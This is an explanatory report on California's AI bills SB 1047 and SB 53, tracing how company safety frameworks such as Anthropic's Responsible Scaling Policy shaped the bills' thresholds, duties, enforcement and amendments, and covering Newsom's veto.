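# California SB 1047, SB 53 and the Writing of Company AI Safety Frameworks into Law

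## Company safety frameworks and the two California bills

California's legislature has passed two bills requiring AI developers to write down how they guard against catastrophe and to follow what they wrote. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both bills.

In 2023, before Wiener introduced his bills, the companies that build the most capable AI models began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, under titles like "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". In a company framework, an AI developer says how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Both of Wiener's bills called for such a document, termed a "safety and security protocol" in SB 1047 and a "frontier AI framework" in SB 53.

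### What a company framework contains

Most frameworks have a similar structure. The developer identifies categories of risk, nearly always including biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each category, it describes the capability at which a model would become dangerous, the tests (usually called evaluations) that would reveal that capability, and the safeguards it would then apply. A governance section specifies who inside the company checks that all this happens. The central element is the if-then commitment, a promise to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, once a model reaches a stated capability.

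Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first framework on 19 September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) is loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, pairs a degree of danger with a set of precautions. A chess program is at ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge, but that knowledge was too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker. The provisions on biological weapons at the next level, ASL-3, are a good example of an if-then commitment.

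A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with what people could already do using search engines and textbooks. Anthropic took a catastrophe to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The baseline excluded other companies' chatbots, so Anthropic could not justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's. Anthropic also gave a model no credit for being trained to refuse harmful requests, because someone who stole it could probably undo that with a little further training. The threshold therefore covered anything a model could do after extra work costing up to 1% as much as its original training.

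Anthropic did not yet have settled tests for biological weapons risks. It planned to work out with biosecurity experts which attackers might try what, which abilities would help them most, and what measurable signs would reveal those abilities. It was more exact about timing. It would run the tests every three months, and also each time a model's "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power, grew fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger early, with a sixfold safety margin. For example, if real danger begins at 6 units of effective compute, the tests should trigger at 1 unit. A model tested just below 1 unit would not trigger them, but its next test would come just below 4, still short of the danger.

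The required safeguards came in two stages. Before training an ASL-3 model any further, Anthropic had to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and even a state would find the theft expensive. Before anyone inside or outside the company could use the model, world-class experts had to attack its defences and fail to extract seriously useful help. The company guessed that this testing would take many dozens of hours per topic. Automated filters also had to check for misuse, and the company had to keep records of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days.

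If a model triggered a test before the security measures were ready, Anthropic promised to pause training and study the model. If the test proved too cautious, the company could write a better one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to ASL-3, training had to wait for the security measures. If it had already passed the ASL-3 threshold, staff would lock down the weights and senior executives would consider deleting them. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

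The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A designated Responsible Scaling Officer would report to both every quarter. No outside authority was responsible for enforcing the policy.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) later judged that the safeguards had proved feasible but that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. A statute built around capability thresholds faces the same difficulty.

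### The successors and the Seoul promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed Anthropic's policy. The three differ more in vocabulary than in logic. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into "High", which calls for safeguards before release, and "Critical", which calls for them during development as well. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets a "critical capability level" at the minimum capability a model would need to do so. In the version current in late 2025, a model met OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gave a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's test is similar but uses a different baseline year.

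In May 2024 the practice spread from a few companies to much of the industry, at least on paper. The British and South Korean governments, hosts of an AI summit in Seoul, announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. An archived copy, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists nine American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI) and seven organisations from other countries (Mistral AI, Cohere, Zhipu.ai, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds at which risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if no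 safeguard could keep the risk under the threshold.

Not all of the original sixteen companies have published a framework. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which advised Anthropic on the first policy when it was called ARC Evals, keeps a running comparison of those that exist. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, but only eight state conditions for halting development and only nine set capability thresholds. The three without thresholds therefore don't specify the condition that would trigger an if-then commitment.

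The wording is often loose even where the commitment exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The criteria are strict for a young field, as the researchers acknowledge, and the scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. More tellingly, the paper found that most of the companies qualify serious steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". An outsider cannot easily show that a company has broken a commitment worded this way.

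### Why both bills start at 10^26 operations

A legislature that wants to regulate only the most capable models needs some way to pick them out. Both bills use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model, and both draw the line at 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it. Ten thousand such chips running flat out would take nearly four months. (The threshold is a total and not a speed, though the Assembly's analysis of SB 53 at one point has it as operations "per second".)

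Compute is a stand-in for capability. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reasoned that AI has progressed mostly by putting more resources into training, so the frontier models at any given time are generally the ones that took the most computing power. Compute is also more practical than any test of capability because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The 10^26 threshold matches the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set reporting duties for models above that size. Wiener said SB 1047 drew heavily on the order. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above a threshold ten times lower, 10^25.

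Training compute is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. Newsom argued in his veto message that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a giant one. Training methods also improve, so the compute needed for a given capability may fall while the threshold in the statute stays the same. Wiener still kept the 10^26 threshold in SB 53, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the legislature should update the definition of a frontier model. Each bill also pairs compute with a financial threshold, which keeps its main duties from falling on small firms. In SB 1047 this was a training cost above $100 million. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

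### From committee to governor

A California bill starts in the house of the legislator who introduces it, which for Wiener is the Senate. The Rules Committee assigns it to committees that specialise in its subject, which hold hearings, propose amendments and vote. If the bill would cost the state a significant amount, the Appropriations Committee usually puts it on a "suspense file" and later decides on all the bills in the file together. The full house then votes, and the other house goes through much the same process. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote again to accept the changes.

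SB 53 took just under nine months to complete this process. According to *CA SB53*, the legislative tracker LegiScan's record of the bill, the Senate approved it 37–0 on 28 May 2025. At that stage it dealt mainly with whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. In July, while the bill was in the Assembly, Wiener expanded it to require published safety documents. Amendments on 5 September then narrowed it and sent it back to the privacy committee for another hearing, held the day before the Assembly's final vote. The Senate accepted the new text on 13 September, and the bill reached Newsom ten days later.

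The governor can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. Newsom vetoed nearly 16% of the 1,200 bills that legislators sent him in 2024, according to the news outlet CalMatters (2024). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The final votes on SB 1047 were 30–9 in the Senate and 48–16 in the Assembly, according to LegiPlex. The Senate total would have been enough to override the veto, but the Assembly total was six votes short, and the legislature did not override it.

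Two state offices administer SB 53. The Attorney General, California's chief law officer, enforces it by seeking civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explained to clients. The same office receives reports from whistleblowers inside the companies. The Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, collects reports of serious AI incidents, which developers must normally file within 15 days. It also receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally. Neither office approves a framework before a company publishes it.

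The two bills moved through nearly the same calendar a year apart.

| Step | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 7 February 2024 | 7 January 2025 |
| First Senate vote | 21 May 2024 (32–1) | 28 May 2025 (37–0) |
| Main late amendments | August 2024 | July 2025 (expanded); 5 September 2025 (narrowed) |
| Assembly vote | 28 August 2024 (48–16) | 12 September 2025 (59–7) |
| Final Senate vote | 29 August 2024 (30–9) | 13 September 2025 (29–8) |
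| Governor's decision | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 |

### Cause and credit

Anthropic's policy came out nearly five months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, which suggests that the legislators copied the companies. But Anthropic also linked its policy to government plans, writing in the 2023 document that its commitments were in the spirit of both ARC Evals' ideas and "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2023) offered the policy to policymakers as useful inspiration. Anticipatory compliance is when a firm that expects a law adopts a practice early, either to be ready for the law or to influence its terms. This raises the question of whether the companies would have written their frameworks if they had not seen legislation coming.

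It is hard to tell how much of the resulting safety is due to SB 53 and how much to the firms that adopted frameworks before the law required them. When a legislature codifies a voluntary practice, or turns it into a legal duty, firms that already follow the practice can look fully compliant on the first day without having changed anything. The law's additionality is the difference between what those firms did under it and what they would have done without it. Some of that difference may be invisible for years, because a company that would have dropped its framework under commercial pressure, but kept it because of the law, looks the same from outside as one that never considered dropping it.

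## How SB 1047 turned company frameworks into a legal duty

Wiener published an outline of his AI bill in September 2023, the same month Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The outline drew little comment, and he introduced the full text as SB 1047 the following February. By August 2024, legislators had removed the bill's central test, replaced its planned regulator and changed the legal standard that developers had to meet. They kept the requirement that anyone developing a very large model write a safety and security protocol and follow it.

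### The February version

As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with that many operations, so a developer could not avoid coverage by training more efficiently. Wiener added the $100 million cost threshold later in the spring.

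Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a "hazardous capability" or come close to having one. The harms that counted were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it, and other threats of similar severity. A developer that made the determination certified it under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. A developer that could not make the determination had to write a protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down.

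SB 1047's definition of a hazardous capability closely resembles the ASL-3 threshold in Anthropic's policy. The harm had to be significantly harder to cause without a covered model, which, as in Anthropic's policy, excluded competitors' frontier models from the comparison. The definition also included abilities that appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to bring them out.

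A coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the determination a catch-22, because a developer could not rule out capabilities in a model it had not yet trained. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, answered that developers only had to decide whether they could make the determination. It said most would probably find that they could not, and would train under a protocol instead.

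In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model "before it exists". They also saw little sense in exempting some very large models from a bill that treated very large models as inherently risky. Wiener accepted their amendment in June, which changed the protocol from a fallback to a duty for every covered developer.

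### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as sent to Newsom, applied to models above both the compute and the cost threshold. It also applied to a company that fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could revise the compute figures, but the dollar figures would change only with inflation or a new law.

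Under the June version, the original developer remained responsible for copies that other people fine-tuned with less compute than the fine-tuning threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of such copies. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). But OpenAI said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens. A tiny fraction of the original compute might therefore be enough to make a safe model unsafe, and the developer would have been responsible for changes made with nearly a third of it.

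Developers had to have the protocol in place before training began, and it had to specify protections that, if carried out, would amount to reasonable care against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the final bill's term for the catastrophes it listed. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure and explain how the tests covered later modifications, including the possibility that someone would use the model to build another dangerous one. It also had to describe when the developer would shut the model down and how the protocol itself could change.

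The developer had to state its commitments objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to readily check whether it had kept them. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which Stelling and colleagues later found in most companies' frameworks, would have been hard to defend under that rule. The developer also had to put senior staff in charge of carrying out the protocol as written, review it every year and publish a copy. It could redact trade secrets and material dangerous to public safety, but the Attorney General could ask for the full version.

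Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. This was an if-then commitment in statutory form. It was weaker than Anthropic's own commitment in one respect, since Anthropic had promised to pause training if its security measures were not ready. The February version of the bill barred developers from starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained, but the June amendments removed that ban.

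Several other duties supported the protocol:

- **Shutdown.** The developer had to be able to stop the training of the model and the operation of every copy it controlled. Open-source developers had feared a built-in kill switch, and the June amendments made clear that copies outside the developer's control did not count.
- **Audits.** From 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance each year, with access to unredacted documents, and the developer would publish a redacted report. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had asked for mandatory audits in April, arguing that large companies "should not be grading their own homework".
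- **Incident reports.** The developer had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about events such as the theft of model weights or a serious failure of controls. Near misses counted, provided they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.
- **Whistleblowers.** Employees, contractors and even unpaid advisers could take concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The protection extended to warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill, and to dangers that broke no law.

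SB 1047 also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off. The definition covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, which is fast enough to perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

### What the drafters borrowed

Wiener acknowledged borrowing from the industry, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill's duties were "modeled on responsible best practices pioneered by leading developers". Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, described the bill's content as best practices that leading companies already used. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the campaign's website, listed capability testing and "Safety & Security protocols" among the precautions that many frontier developers had already taken.

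None of these statements identifies a particular company's framework as the bill's template. Senate staff compared the bill with the voluntary commitments seven companies made at the White House in July 2023. The passages the staff quoted covered testing before release, the security of model weights and the reporting of vulnerabilities, but contained no capability thresholds or promise to withhold a dangerous model. Anthropic's policy is the closest precedent for those two features.

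The drafters did not necessarily copy Anthropic. Wiener's outline came out in the same month as the policy, and he and Anthropic drew on the same outside experts. METR, the evaluator that had advised Anthropic, took no position on the bill, but its policy director, Chris Painter, came to the Assembly hearing in June to answer technical questions for Wiener.

CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), a transcript of that hearing, records how the bill's backers used the companies' promises. Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, pointed out that Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised similar action in Seoul a month earlier. The Seoul commitments came too late to be a source for the original draft. Kagan said that relying on promises alone would punish responsible companies, which would fall behind in a race. Wiener argued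 that nobody could know who would run the companies in a year or five years, or what profit pressure they would face.

The promises also helped the bill's backers answer the charge that it was unworkable. Painter estimated that testing for the hazardous capabilities covered by the bill took weeks and cost from hundreds of thousands to several million dollars. That is a single-digit percentage of the cost of a $100 million training run.

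The table compares Anthropic's original policy with the bill that passed.

| Element | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold | Substantially higher risk of catastrophe than with search engines and textbooks | Unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm |
| Testing | Every three months, and at each fourfold rise in effective compute | A procedure that the developer designs, with repeatable tests |
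| Response to danger | Pause training until security is ready; no use until safeguards withstand expert attack | No release or ordinary use while an unreasonable risk remains |
| Changes to the document | Board approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The developer's own procedure; publication within 30 days of a material change |
| Final judge of adequacy | Anthropic | A court |
| Outside enforcement | None | The Attorney General |

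### What no company had volunteered

The items in the last two rows of the table drew much of the opposition. Wiener said at the June hearing that he thought the fundamental objection was to liability, since the companies had already agreed to do the testing.

The February version required the protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm. By June the bill included a definition stating that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. The final text used "reasonable care" instead, which changed the test from how confident anyone can be that the precautions will work to whether the developer behaved as a careful developer would.

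Reasonable care was already a familiar standard in California, where people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Wiener argued that AI developers could be sued for negligence with or without his bill. But an ordinary negligence claim requires an injury, while SB 1047 applied the standard to a developer's precautions, starting before training, and allowed the state to enforce it.

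A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill made all four considerations "relevant but not conclusive". Because of the comparison with other developers, one company's voluntary framework could be used as evidence against another company.

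The state would also have helped define good precautions. Under the February version, a new Frontier Model Division would have issued guidance that developers had to implement, and could have set further criteria for the protocol. The final bill only required developers to consider guidance, which the Government Operations Agency would have issued each year with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. A company that ignored this guidance would still probably have found it harder to prove reasonable care.

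Finally, the bill allowed enforcement before any harm occurred, although Wiener played this down. He told the hearing that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe had happened and the developer had not done its safety evaluation. But in the final text, the main civil penalty applied to violations that caused death, bodily harm or property damage on any scale, and to violations that posed an imminent risk to public safety. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, even without harm or imminent risk.

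### When a company follows an unreasonable framework

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing to train a model. Its protocol calls for biology tests on both the finished model and a copy fine-tuned to remove its refusals. The developer spends only $100 on that fine-tuning, while its competitors spend $10,000. The model passes every test, and the developer releases it for anyone to download. Six weeks later, a university laboratory spends $2,000 on fine-tuning and gets a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, though nobody has been harmed.

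Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have gone to court at once. The developer would argue that it had followed every rule in its protocol, and the court would have to take that into account. But the court would also consider the protocol's quality and how it compared with competitors' protocols, and both would count against the developer. If the court found that the developer had not taken reasonable care, the developer would have broken the law despite following its own protocol.

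The court could then order the company to withdraw the model and write a better protocol, though the order would not retrieve copies people had already downloaded. If the violation also posed an imminent risk to public safety, the company could owe up to $20 million, or $60 million for a repeat violation.

Under a voluntary framework, the same company has kept its promise. No statute specifies how hard it must try to break its own safeguards, so the state has no legal basis for objecting that the framework is too weak. The company might tighten its tests out of embarrassment. If somebody later used the model to hurt people, the victims could sue for negligence, and the framework would be evidence of how careful the company had been.

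A developer that skipped a test in its protocol would have violated SB 1047's duty to carry out the protocol as written, even if its other precautions were excellent. This would have given companies a reason to promise less in their protocols. Courts would also have considered a protocol's quality, which would have discouraged weak promises, but the bill set no fixed minimum. If the whole industry ran weak tests, comparing a company with its competitors would have helped every company.

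### Supporters and opponents

The bill met little resistance at first. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* records no votes against it in Senate committees, and only one senator voted against it on the floor in May. In the final votes in late August, nine senators and 16 Assembly members voted against it.

The bill's sponsors included Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund's sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published a statement in 2023 comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill, and Hinton called for legislation "with real teeth". The service workers' union SEIU California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the bill.

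Opponents of SB 1047 included the California Chamber of Commerce, most of the technology industry's trade associations, the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, and nine members of Congress from California, among them Nancy Pelosi. Chamber of Progress, one of the trade associations, argued that the bill would force developers to write "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff replied that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the statement on extinction risk from AI.

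Other objections were more practical. The founder of a San Diego weather-forecasting company admitted at the June hearing that the bill would not cover its model. The worry was that small firms, which build on large models, would suffer if the developers of those models invested less or had to shut a model down. The Chamber of Commerce complained mainly that developers would be liable for misuse by other people and that the requirements were vague. The Senate's staff partly agreed about the vagueness, noting how many of the bill's definitions depended on what was "reasonable".

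The companies that had their own frameworks did not unite in support of the bill. OpenAI opposed it, and Anthropic sent a letter requesting changes, some of which were included in the August amendments. In *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges*, Lacourt (2024) reported that the bill was "causing quite a stir" among technology giants including Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

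### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill determined which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He said any solution should be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

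Newsom wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that the consequences for bad actors had to be "clear and enforceable". He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act without Congress. He did not specifically criticize the audits, the shutdown requirement or the Attorney General's powers, so on its face the veto was about which models the bill covered.

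The point about small models was accurate. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the $100 million minimum would still have excluded a cheap, specialised model. The trade groups had made the same argument in April, when they told the Senate that smaller models could present much greater risks than larger ones.

The complaint about high-risk settings was harder to reconcile with support for protocols, because company frameworks assess what a model can do before anyone knows how people will use it. A model that can help build a weapon is dangerous in any product. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that the alternative was to let companies develop systems unsafely and then restrict their uses, with no way to enforce the restrictions.

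The weight of SB 1047's duties probably counted for more in Newsom's veto than his message suggests. KQED reported that Wiener had spent the year before the veto in a "pitched battle" with prominent figures in the AI industry. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, kept the same compute threshold, which suggests that the size threshold was not what mattered most to him. It too misses small, specialised models and takes no account of the setting in which people use a model. Newsom had more evidence by then, because a working group he convened after the veto had reported in June 2025, but the duties had also become much lighter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and notes that it sets no particular standards for what companies disclose.

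## How companies and the governor's working group narrowed the duty

The narrowing began two months before Newsom's veto. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee SB 1047 had to pass. The company did not support the bill but promised to if legislators made every change on a long list. Wiener put some of those changes into SB 1047 that August, and more of them appeared in SB 53 a year later. SB 53 does not include liability after a catastrophe, the change Anthropic called the core of its proposal.

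### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic agreed with the bill's aims. It wrote that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and described the safety and security protocol as similar in spirit to its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It had used that policy for two major product launches and found the burden reasonable for any company able to spend $100 million on training a model. But it objected to the state judging a protocol before anything had gone wrong.

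Anthropic's main reason was that nobody yet knew what a good protocol looked like. Its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's own policy, and the first launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities. The company called such policies "wet clay" and wrote that premature rules might lock the industry into poor practices.

Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence instead:

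- Developers of models costing more than $100 million would have to write and publish a protocol, but would decide for themselves what went into it.
- Before any harm, the state could act only against a developer that failed to write, publish or carry out its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.
- After a catastrophe, a court would consider the protocol's quality in deciding whether the developer had used reasonable care. If a poor protocol had materially contributed to the disaster, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

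The letter was not quite consistent about what the state could enforce before harm occurred. In the summary, Anthropic wanted the state to enforce only the requirements that developers publish their protocols and be honest about them. Its detailed list of amendments also let the state act when a developer failed to carry out its own protocol, and SB 53 follows the list on this point.

Anthropic justified shared liability by comparing AI models with laptops. Courts do not blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses it to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented the attack. But a developer can train an AI model not to help with one, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

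The developer in the earlier example spends $100 trying to break its own safeguards while its competitors spend $10,000. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have challenged that test before the model hurt anyone, whereas under Anthropic's version the state would normally have had to wait until it did. If someone then used the model to kill hundreds of people, the $100 would count against the developer in court. That gives a company a reason to test well, but a limited one, because the damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns.

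Anthropic made several smaller requests that followed from the same view. It saw no need for the Frontier Model Division, the new regulator in the bill, if the state was not going to set standards. It wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, arguing that a short deadline would distract the people handling it. It wanted whistleblower protection for employees only, since the wording on contractors could cover anyone from data labellers to food vendors. It also asked legislators to drop a rule requiring uniform prices for computing power and AI models, and the identity checks on customers of large computing clusters, which it said duplicated federal requirements.

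### What Wiener accepted in August 2024

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August, as it left Wicks's committee. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes and gives reasons for most of them. One change responded to objections to uniform pricing from startups as well as larger companies. Another let developers specify their tests before releasing a model instead of before training it, because they often cannot know that early which tests they will need. Anthropic had made the same point about training runs that last for months.

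Wiener credited Anthropic with some of the changes. He said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*. The article also reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. This overstated the change, since the state kept some powers to act before any harm.

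On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company thought the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs, but it was not certain and did not ask him to sign. It thought it had won two important things: companies would have to adopt a protocol and be honest about it but could choose the details themselves, and their liability for a disaster would depend partly on the protocol's quality.

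Anthropic also listed the changes it had not won. The incident deadline, the whistleblower provisions and the checks on computing customers were the same, and the Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred. Anthropic's subtler worry was that audits might still lead the state to set standards for protocols. The Government Operations Agency would write binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with every requirement, including reasonable care.

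Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said Wiener's amendments were "more about optics than substance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He thought they appeased a couple of leading AI companies but did little for universities and open-source developers.

The table follows Anthropic's main requests into the amended SB 1047 and then into SB 53 as Newsom signed it.

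| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after August 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Published protocol, with content left to the company | Published, but had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Published; the law lists topics but sets no standard |
| Before harm, enforce only publication, implementation, honesty and imminent catastrophe | Main penalties only for harm or imminent risk; court orders for any violation | Penalties for failing to publish, report or comply, and for false statements |
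| After a catastrophe, protocol's quality counts toward liability | Accepted, as one factor in reasonable care | Absent |
| No Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but another agency took over its main jobs | No regulator that sets standards |
| 15 days to report incidents | Refused; 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| No whistleblower protection for contractors | Refused, with lighter duties for contractors' own firms | Only employees who work on safety risks |
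| No identity checks on computing customers | Refused | Absent |
| No uniform pricing | Accepted | Absent |
| No mention of perjury | Accepted | Absent |
| Secure model weights instead of deleting them | Deletion no longer named as a remedy | No such remedy |

With SB 53, Anthropic eventually got most of what Wiener had refused it in 2024: the 15-day reporting deadline, the exclusion of contractors and the end of the customer checks. But SB 53 is weaker in two respects than the bill Anthropic had offered to support. It has no equivalent of Anthropic's liability proposal, which Wiener had accepted in 2024. Victims of a disaster could still sue for negligence under ordinary law, but the statute does not require courts to weigh the quality of the developer's framework. It also gives the state no separate power to act against an imminent catastrophe, a power Anthropic had been willing to accept.

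The missing liability matters because Anthropic itself had argued that disclosure was not enough. In its August letter, it warned Newsom that under transparency rules alone, companies could declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It wanted a stronger incentive alongside disclosure, and suggested liability, insurance rules or private regulators with a stake in preventing disasters.

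### What the rest of the industry wanted in 2024

No other large developer made a comparable public offer. Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times that the company agreed with Wiener's goals but feared the bill would harm innovation, especially in open-source AI. Meta gives away its Llama models for others to build on, so it had more reason than most to worry about being held responsible for what other people did with them. McKinley called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", which suggests that Meta would rather have seen the bill fail than negotiate its wording. Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI wanted federal policy instead of state policy.

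Like Anthropic, the trade associations disliked vague requirements, but they also objected to liability for other people's misuse, a liability Anthropic would have partly kept.

Wiener's concessions did not end opposition to the bill. On the day he announced his amendments, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Newsom vetoed it, and Wiener's next bill would also need his signature.

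### The working group's case for disclosure

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three people to lead a study of how California should regulate frontier AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed the bill, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June. The writers and advisers all came from universities or Carnegie. The draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047.

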